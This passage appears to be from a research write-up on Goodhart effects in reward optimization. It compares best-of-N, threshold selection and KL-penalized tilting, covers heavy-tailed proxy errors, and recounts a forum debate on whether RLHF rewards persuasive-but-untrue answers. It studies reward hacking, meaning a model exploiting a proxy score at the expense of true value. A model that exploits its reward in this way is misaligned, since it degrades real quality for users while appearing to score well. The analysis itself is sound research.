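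Transforming the score also changes the dependence. If training optimizes s(U) minus β times KL, the weight is exp(s(U)/β), and V and X are sure to stay independent only if s is a straight line. Suppose the reward equals the score up to a cap c and stays at c for higher scores. All outputs that reach the cap get the same weight, and as β falls, the other outputs' weights become negligible by comparison, so the optimum approaches threshold selection with the cutoff at c. In the standard normal case with c = 3.29, the cutoff for the top 1%, the correlation between V and X is about −0.38 at β = 0.53 and approaches −0.82 as β goes to zero. Theorems 5 and 6, the threshold results, then describe what happens as a designer raises the cap under very weak regularization.

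A sigmoid, which maps scores smoothly into a fixed range, is convex below its midpoint and concave above it, so the overall correlation depends on where the optimized outputs lie. Under strong optimization, most of them lie above the midpoint, where the dependence is negative.

A different penalty also changes the weight function. The chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy is the base average of (w − 1)². Maximizing the average score minus β times this divergence, by the same method of setting the derivative to zero, gives

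w(u) = (u − a)/(2β) where this is positive, and 0 elsewhere,

with a chosen so that w averages 1 under the base distribution. The logarithm of a straight line is concave, so V and X become negatively dependent.

If the penalty is strong enough that no weight has to be cut off at zero, the covariance is minus the product of the increases in average V and average X. For the two dice with β = 2.5, the weight is (U − 2)/5, which doubles the probability of a total of 12 and reduces the probability of a total of 2 to zero. The average of each die rises by 7/12, from 3.5 to about 4.08, so the covariance is −(7/12)² ≈ −0.34 and the correlation is about −0.13.

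### The same score by four methods

We can check whether the dependence affects the outcome by comparing the methods at the same average score. Suppose V and X are again independent standard normal variables, and we tune each method until its average score is 3.77, the average for the top 1%.

| Method | Setting | Average true value | Correlation of V and X | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
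| Threshold selection | Top 1% | 1.88 | −0.82 | 4.61 |
| Best-of-N | N of about 157 | 1.88 | −0.71 | 4.06 |
| Chi-squared penalty | Tuned to the same score | 1.88 | −0.69 | 4.11 |
| Exponential tilting | β = 0.53 | 1.88 | 0 | 3.55 |

All four methods give the same average true value, even though the correlation between V and X ranges from −0.82 to 0. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that an optimizer that reweights outputs by their reward alone doesn't change the distribution of outputs within each reward level. In the normal case, the average true value at score u therefore stays at u/2, so methods with equal average scores have equal average true value.

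The methods do differ in the KL column. For threshold selection, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the share kept, −log 0.01, from OpenAI's general formula for keeping a subset of outputs. For best-of-N, it is log N − (N − 1)/N when no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can greatly overstate the divergence once N is large compared with the number of possible outputs. Tilting has the lowest divergence because tilted distributions achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes.

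Two methods can produce the same average true value but different spreads. Tilting leaves the variance of V at 1, while threshold selection reduces it to 0.55. As a result, 3% of tilted outputs are worse than the average base output, compared with 0.5% of those that pass the threshold. Tilting preserves independence, which is convenient for a proof, but here it also produces more bad outputs.

In tests on language-model outputs, the choice between best-of-N and tilting also can make little difference to average true value. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied exponential tilting to pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, using a separate "gold" reward to measure true value. The gain in gold reward followed the same curve as under best-of-N, growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

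### Many prompts

A chatbot answers many prompts, and training can't change which ones users send. The KL-penalized optimum therefore tilts the distribution of answers to each prompt separately, with a different normalizing constant for each. When we pool answers across prompts, an answer's weight depends on its prompt as well as its score, so the curvature rule no longer applies.

Suppose two prompts, A and B, are equally common. For each prompt, V and X are independent and normal with mean zero. Both have variance 1 for prompt A and variance 4 for prompt B. Before training, V and X are uncorrelated when pooled across the two prompts, but they aren't independent, because extreme values of both are more common for prompt B.

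Tilting raises the average of a normal variable by its variance divided by β. At β = 1, the averages of V and X both become 1 for prompt A and both become 4 for prompt B. Both averages are 1.5 below the midpoint of 2.5 for prompt A and 1.5 above it for prompt B. Pooling the prompts gives a covariance of 1.5 × 1.5 = +2.25 and a correlation of 0.47, although V and X are still independent within each prompt.

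Swapping the variances of X gives it variance 4 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B. The optimized averages of V and X are then 1 and 4 for prompt A, and 4 and 1 for prompt B. The pooled covariance becomes −2.25 and the correlation −0.47. In the first case, the prompt with more variance in V also has more variance in X, and in the second it has less. A researcher who wants to know whether training made error depend on true value should therefore compare answers to the same prompt.

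### Is filtering safer than reinforcement learning?

In December 2022, researchers on the AI Alignment Forum debated whether training a model on a score carries more Goodhart risk than filtering its outputs by that score. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, had written that RLHF didn't seem worse than alternatives such as filtering. A researcher who posts as davidad disagreed. Human raters reward signs of quality, such as looking well reasoned, and in ordinary text these signs accompany real quality. davidad argued that filtering keeps this association, while reinforcement learning pushes the model to break it.

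Buck replied that RLHF with a KL penalty ends at the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the score, and that this is generally no worse in this respect than best-of-N. Which method does worse at a given score depends on the joint distribution of score and true value.

The weight function supports Buck on the exact optimum. Filtering and tilting both leave the distribution of true value at each score unchanged, and in the normal case they tie. If "association" means the correlation between true value and score among the outputs, filtering to the top 1% lowers it from 0.71 to 0.30, while tilting leaves it at 0.71.

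The replies in davidad's favour describe training that doesn't reach this optimum. Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, imagined a model that divides its effort among three components, which make answers both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. If the model's outputs are filtered for persuasiveness, the surviving answers are also truer on average. But if training adjusts the division of effort and the third component is the most persuasive, training puts all the effort into it and average truthfulness falls to zero. Paul Christiano pointed out that this model cannot represent the filtered distribution, and that with a KL penalty the mismatch can only come from such a limit on the model. Erik Jenner made a similar point with two positively correlated normal variables. Choosing the sample with the highest value of one will usually give a high value of the other, but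 training could shift the average of the first without changing the average of the second.

But tilting has its own weakness, even at its exact optimum. LawrenceC, another participant, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Keeping only scores above 99 selects the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty, β has to be above about 7,200 to keep that sentence below half of all outputs, and the average score of the ordinary sentences then rises only from 50 to 50.1. Unless the designer caps the reward, the KL-penalized policy is therefore either almost unchanged or dominated by the adversarial sentence. Keeping the top 1% avoids this because it never multiplies any output's probability by more than 100, whereas the weight in exponential tilting has no fixed limit.

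In *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, Charlie Steiner made a related case for a different kind of conditioning. He proposed to train a model to predict text given its human rating, then ask it for text with a high rating. Asking for a rating that people regularly achieve should exploit the raters less than seeking the highest possible score. Steiner conceded that this method still exploits them somewhat, and more so as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

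Buck also cited Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy and true scores were related in a similar way under best-of-N and reinforcement learning. LawrenceC added that, at equal proxy scores, the reinforcement-learning policies had moved much further from the base policy in KL divergence. An exact tilt has the lowest divergence of any policy with the same average proxy score, so it would have moved less far than best-of-N. The reinforcement-learning policies were therefore not exact tilts of the base policy, and the guarantee that tilting preserves independence does not apply to them.

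## Heavy tails and the size of the induced dependence

In the normal example, keeping the top 1% of scores produced a correlation of −0.82 between true value and error, yet average true value rose. At much higher thresholds, the correlation is an even poorer guide to average true value. Depending on the tails, it can approach −1 while average true value grows without limit, or approach zero while average true value falls back to its level before selection.

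### Three pairs of tails

A quantity has a Pareto distribution with index a if it exceeds x with probability 1/x^a for every x above 1. A smaller index means a heavier tail. In each row of the table, V and X are independent under the base distribution, and the optimizer keeps only outputs with U > t. The entries are limits as t grows.

| V and X | Correlation of V and X | Correlation of V and U | Average V | A typical selected output |
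|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard normal | −1 | 0 | Grows without limit | V and X each near half the score |
| V standard normal, X Pareto with index 3 | 0 | 0 | Returns to its base level of 0 | Ordinary V, enormous X |
| Both Pareto with index 3 | −0.6 | 0.45 | Grows without limit | Almost all V or almost all X |

When V and X are both standard normal, their correlation after selection is −(1 − k)/(1 + k), where k is the fraction of the score's variance that remains. As the threshold rises, k shrinks to zero and the correlation approaches −1. When one output in a million passes, the correlation is −0.93 and the average true value of the passing outputs is 3.50.

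With a normal V and a Pareto X, nearly every high score comes from a huge error. An output of value v passes if its error exceeds t − v, and Pareto errors of index 3 that exceed a threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. Each extra unit of value therefore goes with 1.5 units less error on average, and the covariance settles near −1.5 instead of zero. But the errors of selected outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.87t, so V accounts for almost none of their variation, and the correlation is about −1.73/t. At t = 100, the correlation is −0.02 and average true value is only 0.03 above its base level.

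When V and X are both Pareto with index 3, a high score almost always comes from one large quantity and one ordinary one, and each is equally likely to be the large one. The large one averages 1.5t, and its square averages 3t². Over all selected outputs, V therefore averages 0.75t and V² averages 1.5t². The average of VX grows only in proportion to t, so in units of t² the covariance is −0.75² = −0.5625. Each variance is 1.5 − 0.5625 = 0.9375, which gives a correlation of −0.6.

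Probabilists call this pattern the principle of a single big jump. According to *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009), when a sum of heavy-tailed variables exceeds a large value, the largest of them is nearly independent of the smallest. So once we know whether a selected output owes its score to V or to X, V and X are almost unrelated. The correlation of −0.6 comes from pooling the outputs where V is large with those where X is large.

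Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studied how two independent non-negative variables with the same distribution share a fixed sum d as d grows. Under some technical conditions, both shares approach one half if the logarithm of the density is eventually concave. If it is eventually convex, one variable accounts for nearly all of the sum (a single big jump). Exponential variables lie on the boundary between these cases, and each share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

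Tail weight alone does not determine whether a large sum comes from a single big jump or an even split. Lehtomaa compares densities proportional to e^(−x−√x) and e^(−x+√x), which are both light-tailed. The first produces a single big jump even though its tail is lighter, while the second produces an even split.

### Why an extreme error leaves true value unchanged

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues covers the case of a normal V and a Pareto X. After selection, the density of V is proportional to f(v) · P(X > t − v), where f is its base density. Dividing by the constant P(X > t) gives f(v) · Q(v), with

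Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

Q(v) is the chance that an output of true value v passes, divided by the chance that an output of true value zero passes. Suppose X is Pareto with index 3 and t is 1,000. Then an output of true value 10 is only 3% more likely to pass than one of true value zero. If X is instead standard normal and t is 10, an output of true value just 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one of true value zero.

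The theorem requires X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. In other words, a large sum almost always contains one large error. The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t.

Between −h and h, Q is close to 1, so selection barely changes the distribution of V. As h grows, this region holds nearly all the probability. Below −h, outputs are rare under the base distribution, and selection makes them rarer because they need an even larger error to be selected. The proof must then show that values of V above h do not raise the average.

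When V is between h and t − h, an output passes only if X is also fairly large. For example, suppose V is Pareto with index 5, X is Pareto with index 3 and t is 1,000. The chance that X alone exceeds 1,000 is 10⁻⁹. The chance that both V and X exceed 500 is about 3 × 10⁻²², so outputs where both are large make up a negligible part of those selected.

An output with V above t − h passes largely because of its true value. In the example, V exceeds 1,000 with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so these outputs are about one in a million of those selected. Their average true value is 1,250, but they are so rare that they add only about 0.001 to the average across all selected outputs. At t = 10,000, they add a tenth as much.

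This last region explains why the theorem requires V's tail to be lighter than X's "by more than a linear factor", in the words of *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum version of the proof. Outputs that pass the threshold because of V alone have a true value of at least roughly t, so their contribution vanishes only if their share of passing outputs falls faster than 1/t. For Pareto variables, this means V's index must exceed X's by more than 1, so a heavier-tailed error is not enough by itself to cancel the gains. If V has index 3.5 and X has index 3, errors still account for most high scores, but average true value is about 44 at t = 1,000 and about 140 at t = 10,000.

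### True value and score among the top outputs

El-Mhamdi and Hoang approach the same problem through a different correlation. They keep the top fraction α of outputs by score and ask whether true value still goes up with the score among them. Their quantity is the correlation of V with U, while induced dependence concerns V and X. The two are linked by

Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X),

so V and X can be negatively correlated while V and U are positively correlated, as they are for two normal variables.

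When V and X are normal, and X has ε times the standard deviation of V, the correlation of V with U for small α is approximately

1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

If the true value V and the error are independent and normal, the correlation between the proxy and V among the selected outputs goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. With equal variances, it is 0.30 for the top 1%, 0.19 for the top one in a million and 0.13 for the top one in a trillion. If the error has a tenth of the standard deviation of V, the correlation is still about 0.7 when only one output in 5 × 10²¹ is selected.

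El-Mhamdi and Hoang next take V to be uniform between 0 and 1 and the error to be exponential. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the correlation is exactly zero and average true value stops changing. The chance of passing is then proportional to e^(λv), where 1/λ is the average error, so raising the threshold further selects the same mix of true values. Average true value stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ,

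which is 0.58 if the average error is 1 and 0.90 if it is 0.1. The base average is 0.5, so selection retains a real gain even though V no longer rises with the score.

If the error instead follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative at high thresholds and then approaches zero from below. Average true value rises and then falls back to 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal errors numerically, and average true value seemed to rise, fall and rise again, though they cautioned that the computations might be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary, because log-normal errors are subexponential and Theorem 5 implies that average true value eventually returns to 0.5.

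### Mean excess explains the sign

One derivation covers the normal, exponential and power-law results. Define the error's mean excess over a level s as

e(s) = E[X − s | X > s].

This is the average amount by which errors larger than s exceed s. *Estimation of a monotone mean residual life* (Kochar, Mukerjee and Samaniego) describes the same function in survival analysis, where it is the remaining life expectancy of someone who has reached age s.

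An output of value v passes only if its error exceeds t − v. Its average error is then t − v + e(t − v), and adding v gives an average score of t + e(t − v). The constant t does not affect covariance, so

Cov(V, U | U > t) = Cov(V, e(t − V) | U > t).

The higher the true value, the lower the threshold the error must exceed. The sign of the covariance therefore depends on whether errors exceed a low threshold by more or less than they exceed a high one.

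| Error | Mean excess e(s) | As s rises | Correlation of V and U among selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.37 at s = 2, 0.23 at s = 4 | Falls | Positive |
| Exponential with average 1 | 1 for every s above 0 | Stays flat | Zero, once the threshold exceeds every V |
| Pareto with index 3 | s/2 for s above 1 | Rises | Negative, once the threshold exceeds every V by at least 1 |

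An output with a low true value needs a larger error to pass the selection threshold. With Pareto errors, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average, so the least valuable of the selected outputs have the highest average scores. With normal errors, outputs that need a large error barely pass, so the more valuable outputs still tend to score highest.

A density whose logarithm is concave has a falling mean excess, and one whose logarithm is convex has a rising one. (Lehtomaa's note states the corresponding rule for failure rates the wrong way round, but its main results do not depend on it.)

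The condition about the threshold matters when V is unbounded. No Pareto error is below 1, so for s below 1 the mean excess is the average error minus s, which falls as s rises. Outputs valuable enough to pass with almost no help from error are in this range, and they push the covariance upward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem for two power laws does not account for their effect in one case. As printed, it gives a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail. But the constant in their proof has the required sign only if V's index exceeds X's by more than 1, the same gap that Theorem 5 requires. For a smaller gap, the same formula gives a positive correlation, and their expression for average true value grows without limit.

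### Negative correlation and lost gains

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a negative correlation between V and U as a "strong" Goodhart's law, in which further optimization harms the goal. To see what the sign implies, we can rewrite the covariance in terms of stricter thresholds. Since U − t is the length of the interval of thresholds between t and U, the covariance at t equals

∫ P(U > s | U > t) · ( E[V | U > s] − E[V | U > t] ) ds,

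where the integral runs over all s above t. Each term compares average true value at a stricter threshold with its present average. A negative covariance therefore means that stricter selection would, on a weighted average over those thresholds, lower true value from its present level. The base average does not appear in the formula, and when V and X are independent at the base, average true value never falls below it.

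The two can be far apart. For example, let V be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error X follow a Pareto distribution with index 4 and minimum 0.01.

| Threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average V | Correlation of V and U | Correlation of V and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 1 in 300 | 0.995 | −0.33 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 1 in 340 million | 0.71 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
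| 10 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.54 | −0.02 | −0.09 |

At a threshold of 1.01, selection works almost perfectly even though both correlations are clearly negative. Selecting the best 1 in 300 by true value itself would give an average true value of 0.998, compared with 0.995 here. At a threshold of 10, nearly all the gain is gone, and so are the correlations. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, too, for very small power-law errors with an index near 3, the correlation of V and U approaches −1/2 at a threshold where average true value approaches its maximum.

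They also offer a rule of thumb for when to stop. If V and U have a correlation of ρ under the base distribution, they warn that keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is 48% for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. The rule can be far too cautious. For example, with a uniform V, power-law errors of index 4 and ρ = 0.9, average true value is 0.74 at the top 48% and keeps rising until about the top 13%, where it reaches 0.87.

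The correlation can even stay negative at arbitrarily high thresholds while most of the gain in average true value remains. Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1, and X is one tenth of a variable with density proportional to e^(−x−√x). The mean excess rises, so V and U are negatively correlated at every threshold above 1. But the mean excess rises only towards 0.1, and at high scores the error behaves like an exponential variable with mean 0.1. Average true value therefore declines towards 0.90, well above its base level of 0.5.

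When V is bounded and the error's tail is regular, the sign of the correlation at high thresholds depends on whether the mean excess rises or falls, and the amount of true value that remains depends on the level the mean excess approaches. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the second result for best-of-N with an independent error and a bounded true value. As N grows, the winner's average true value approaches the average under the base distribution reweighted by e^(λV), where λ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density eventually falls. The mean excess approaches 1/λ. For normal errors, λ is infinite and the winner's average true value approaches its maximum. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, λ is finite and the average levels off below that maximum. For heavy-tailed errors with regular densities,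 λ is zero and the average returns to its base value.

The labels in this literature make it easy to confuse a decline in true value from its peak with a fall below the base. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong regime as one in which optimizing the proxy becomes "actively harmful". If the error is independent of true value V, that description is accurate only in comparison with stopping earlier. Majka and El-Mhamdi define "strong" more strictly, reserving it for cases where true value goes to its minimum. Under their definition, power-law errors with a bounded, independent V are "weak", because average true value stays below its maximum but does not collapse. They call the normal case "benign" because V still grows without limit, even though it loses its correlation with the score.

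### How soon the limits appear

The limits can lie far beyond any realistic amount of selection. Kwa and colleagues ran best-of-N on synthetic values and errors, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, true value kept rising as N grew. In five of six combinations with heavy-tailed log-normal or Student-t errors, it rose at first and began to decline when N was around 100 to 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never raised true value appreciably.

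Gui and colleagues ran a similar test with a bounded V, N up to 512 and six base correlations between V and U. The errors followed Student-t distributions, which have power-law tails with an index equal to the degrees of freedom, ν. For ν between 2.5 and 6, true value peaked and then declined at all six correlations. A higher base correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller but did not prevent it. For ν = 30, true value was still rising at N = 512, even though in theory it must eventually return to its base average. It returns at a rate of N^(−1/ν), which at N = 512 is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

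Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare in public collections of real language-model answers scored by learned reward models, and occurred only in code generation. Those collections contain 32 answers per prompt, and the paper proves that no finite pool of answers can rule out a decline at larger N.

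## When the base distribution settles the outcome

Threshold selection and best-of-N usually make V and X dependent even when they start out independent. This doesn't undermine theorems that assume independence if the optimizer reweights outputs by their score alone, because it then can't change the mix of true values among outputs with the same score. The base distribution and the weight function together therefore determine the outcome.

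### Outputs with equal scores

Score-only optimization multiplies the probability of every base output with score u by the same factor w(u). This changes how common outputs with that score are, but not the mix of true values among them. If p(v, u) is the base density of true value V and score U, the optimized density is p(v, u)w(u)/Z, and the optimized density of the score alone is p(u)w(u)/Z. Dividing the first by the second gives p(v, u)/p(u), which is the base distribution of V given U.

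Let m(u) = E[V | U = u] be the average true value of base outputs with score u. Average true value after optimization is then the average of m over the optimized scores:

E_π[V] = E_π[m(U)] = E₀[m(U)w(U)] / E₀[w(U)].

With two dice, ten outcomes pass a threshold of 9. Four of them total 9, three total 10, two total 11 and one totals 12, and the average true values for those totals are 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The overall average is (18 + 15 + 11 + 6)/10 = 5, the same as before. This calculation doesn't use the correlation of −0.5 among the selected outcomes, and lowering the result to allow for that correlation would count the same effect twice.

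Kwa and colleagues rely on this invariance in their proof of Theorem 3. They multiply the probability of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their score distributions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the invariance in an algorithm called HedgeTune. The algorithm takes a sample of base outputs with both proxy and true scores, estimates m at each percentile of the proxy score, and calculates which N would give the best average true value, all without needing to examine the optimized policy.

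A similar result in Bayesian statistics is called Dawid's selection paradox. Suppose a researcher tests ten treatments and reports the one with the best average result. According to Senn (2008), the posterior distribution for that treatment's effect is the same as if it had not been selected for its result. Senn sees no fault in Bayesian inference here, but concludes that priors must be chosen carefully. In score-only optimization, the base distribution corresponds to the prior.

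Assuming independence after optimization would be much more awkward, because each N would need its own assumption. Suppose V and X have positive densities everywhere and are independent under best-of-2. Moving to best-of-3 multiplies each output's probability by a further factor of F(u), which isn't exponential, so V and X become dependent. Independence at the base is a single assumption about a model that exists before reward training, and people can sample and grade that model's outputs.

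A growing error isn't evidence against the assumption either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests tracking how much the gap between average proxy reward and average true reward has widened since the base policy. In the standard normal example, keeping the top 1% widens this gap by 1.88 but also raises average true value by 1.88. The paper sensibly advises reporting the two rewards separately, and treats a rising proxy with falling task performance as the sign of over-optimization.

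### Never worse than the base

If V and X are independent under the base distribution, any weight function that never decreases leaves average true value at least as high as before. The proof is short. Take an output with true value v and average its weight over the possible errors:

W(v) = E₀[w(v + X)].

Because of independence, outputs of every true value face the same distribution of errors. Raising v therefore shifts all the possible scores up by the same amount, and W(v) can't fall. The argument with two random draws that ruled out a positive covariance under thresholds now rules out a negative covariance between V and W(V), which gives

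E_π[V] = E₀[V·W(V)] / E₀[W(V)] ≥ E₀[V],

provided these averages exist.

The result needs no condition on the tails, and it covers thresholds, best-of-N, exponential tilting, capped rewards and the chi-squared penalty. When a chatbot answers many prompts, the result applies to each prompt separately. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves the threshold case differently, by holding the error fixed at x. The rule then keeps only true values above t − x, whose average can't be lower than the average of all true values. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors explained that the post omits cases where true value falls to minus infinity because independence rules them out.

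The guarantee is only that average true value won't fall below its base level. It doesn't rule out a decline from an earlier peak, like the one that power-law errors cause.

### When more optimization keeps helping

A stronger guarantee holds if the error's density g is log-concave, as normal and exponential densities are. Among outputs with score u, the density of V is proportional to f(v)g(u − v). Moving to a higher score u′ multiplies this density by

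g(u′ − v) / g(u − v).

When log g is concave, this ratio never falls as v rises. A higher score therefore shifts the distribution towards higher true values, and m never decreases. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this result for a signal made of a hidden quantity plus independent noise, whatever the distribution of the hidden quantity.

Since m never decreases, stronger optimization never lowers average true value. Suppose the ratio of a new weight function to the old one never falls as the score rises, as is the case with a higher threshold, a larger N or a smaller β. We can then treat the old policy as the starting point and apply the argument with two random draws again, to m(U) and this ratio.

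*Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) reviews a related theorem by Bradley Efron. If V and X are both log-concave, any quantity that increases with both has a higher average at higher scores. In particular, the average error and the average true value both rise with the score. But for m to increase, only the error needs to be log-concave.

Independence isn't essential to this argument. If h(v, x) is the base joint density, m never decreases so long as

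∂² log h/∂x² ≤ ∂² log h/∂v∂x

everywhere. Under independence the right side is zero and the condition is just that the error is log-concave. Saumard and Wellner use a condition on the second derivatives of −log h to extend Efron's theorem to dependent pairs.

### Optimizing more than once

Developers often select outputs in stages. If two stages use the same score, their weights multiply to w₁(u)w₂(u), so the result is still score-only optimization of the original base policy. Applying two thresholds is the same as applying the stricter one, and picking the best of 10 outputs that each won a best-of-10 is the same as best-of-100. Tilting twice with β = 1 is the same as tilting once with β = 0.5.

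V and X are no longer independent after the first stage of selection, so the second stage can't be modelled as if they were. In the standard normal example, keeping the top 10% and then the top 10% of those raises average true value to 1.24 and then to 1.88, a second gain of 0.64. If we modelled the survivors' V and X as independent normal variables with the correct means and variances, we would predict a second gain of 0.95.

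The result is different if the second stage uses a new score, U₂ = V + X₂, whose error X₂ is independent of both V and the first error, X₁. The first stage's weight doesn't involve X₂, so V and X₂ are still independent after it. The first stage's output can therefore serve as a new base, and the second stage can't lower average true value. With dice, we can keep rolls where true value plus error is at least 9, then roll a third die as the new error and apply the same cutoff to true value plus new error. Average true value rises from 3.5 to 5 and then to 5.33.

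In the standard normal case, tilting twice at the same β raises average true value by 2/β, whether or not the second score's error is fresh. But fresh error reduces the total KL divergence from 4/β² to 3/β², because the two rounds push up different errors. Fresh error also helps after catastrophic Goodhart. If strict selection on a heavy-tailed score has returned V to its base distribution, a second score with light-tailed, independent error can select for true value almost as if the first stage had not happened.

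Two scores may share part of their error. For example, two reward models trained on the same human ratings might both overrate long answers. Suppose the errors X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and both are independent of V. After selecting the top 1% by the first score, X₂ averages 0.94 instead of 0, and its correlation with V is −0.32. The second reward model therefore overrates the selected answers on average, even though no one has optimized its score.

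If V is independent of the pair of errors, two stages of selection can't lower average true value below its level in the original base distribution, because the combined weight, averaged over both errors, never falls as v rises. But the second stage can undo the first stage's gain, just as a stricter threshold can undo the gain from a looser one when errors are heavy-tailed.

### The highest scores matter most

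As optimization gets stronger, the average of m(U) depends increasingly on the values of m at extreme scores. An assumption of independence in the base distribution is therefore also a claim about outputs that the base model almost never produces.

Statisticians have studied m in this range because m(u) is also the best estimate of a quantity V after a measurement of u. As the measurement becomes more extreme, the estimate keeps moving with it if the errors are normal, but returns to its value before the measurement if they are heavy-tailed. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* traces this observation to de Finetti in 1961 and credits Dawid, in 1973, with conditions under which the estimate rejects outliers. If V is standard normal and X is Pareto with index 3, m(u) is about 4/u at high scores, so the estimated true value at a score of 100 is about 0.04.

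*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how mistakes at the top affect the outcome in a simpler model. The proxy score is a function of true value, and both are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. At the KL-penalized optimum, the divergence depends only on β, while the weight on m(u) grows like e^(u/β). The table compares two of the paper's proxies, with correlations and averages calculated from its formulas.

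| Proxy | Correlation of V and U at the base | Average V at β = 0.02 | Limit as β goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the order of the top 10% | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the bottom 90% | −0.46 | 0.97 | 1 |

The proxy with a negative correlation does better, and by β = 0.02 the policy has moved only 2.9 nats from the base. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues train on rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) and refine them by comparing very good answers. On medical questions, a model trained this way won 26.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent after one refinement using two answers from a strong model, and 22.4% when the two answers came from a weaker model. The difference fits the theory, although answers from a strong model might improve a rubric for other reasons.

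### An unbiased error that isn't independent

The unbiased-error counterexample by Kwa and colleagues shows how much depends on m at extreme scores. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is uncorrelated with V, and the proxy's correlation with V is 0.52, higher than the 0.45 it would have with an independent error of variance 4.

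At a high threshold t, the chance of passing with V above t falls like e^(−t²/2), while the chance of passing with a large error falls roughly like e^(−t²/8). Nearly all the selected outputs therefore soon have V between −1 and 1. Within that range, the density of V is proportional to

φ(v) · P(Z > (t − v)/2),

where Z is standard normal. An output with V = 1 needs a slightly smaller error than one with V = 0, and at extreme thresholds a slightly smaller error is vastly more likely. At t = 20, the density at V = 1 is about 80 times the density at V = 0. At t = 100, it is about 40 billion times as high. The selected outputs pile up just below 1, at an average distance of roughly 4/t, so the limit is 1 and not 0 as the paper has it.

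| Threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average V | Average V if the error had variance 4 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 million | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 1 in 10²² | 0.77 | 4.05 |

The approach to 1 matters little in practice because it happens at extremely high thresholds. At thresholds that ordinary sampling can reach, average true value rises, then loses more than half of that gain.

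This average changes direction twice, so finding one peak doesn't reveal what happens beyond it. To conclude that average true reward under best-of-N has at most one peak or trough, we need m itself to change direction at most once. A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* omits this condition and, as printed, implies the conclusion for any bounded true reward. Suppose, for example, that m is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and in the top 1%, and 0 elsewhere. Average true value is then 0.41 for one draw, 0.63 for three, 0.29 for 25 and 0.63 again for 100.

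Kwa and colleagues' error has a similar effect under a KL penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) observes that a misspecified reward adds an extra factor to the optimum, which depends on how the spurious part of the reward varies given the true part. In the notation used here, the optimized density of V is proportional to

f(v) · e^(v/β) · E₀[e^(X/β) | V = v].

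Under independence, the last factor is constant and drops out. In the counterexample, it is e^(2/β²) for V between −1 and 1, and 1 elsewhere. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the weight of these mediocre outputs by about 3,000, so the average true value is 0.49 instead of 2, as it would be under independence. As β goes to zero, the average true value approaches 1.

An unbiased error can also make the selected outputs far worse than the base. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an error that averages zero at every true value but grows very fast as true value falls. In a simpler example, true value V is standard normal, and the error X is V² or −V² with equal probability when V is negative and zero otherwise. The score V + X exceeds 20 only if V is above 20, or if V is below −5 and the error is positive. The second case is more than 10⁸⁰ times as common, so the outputs selected for scoring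 above 20 have an average true value of about −5.2.

Real reward models show a milder form of this pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from mathematics and programming, where answers are either correct or wrong. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. They prove that if both sets of scores are normally distributed and those of wrong answers have the larger variance, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches zero as N grows.

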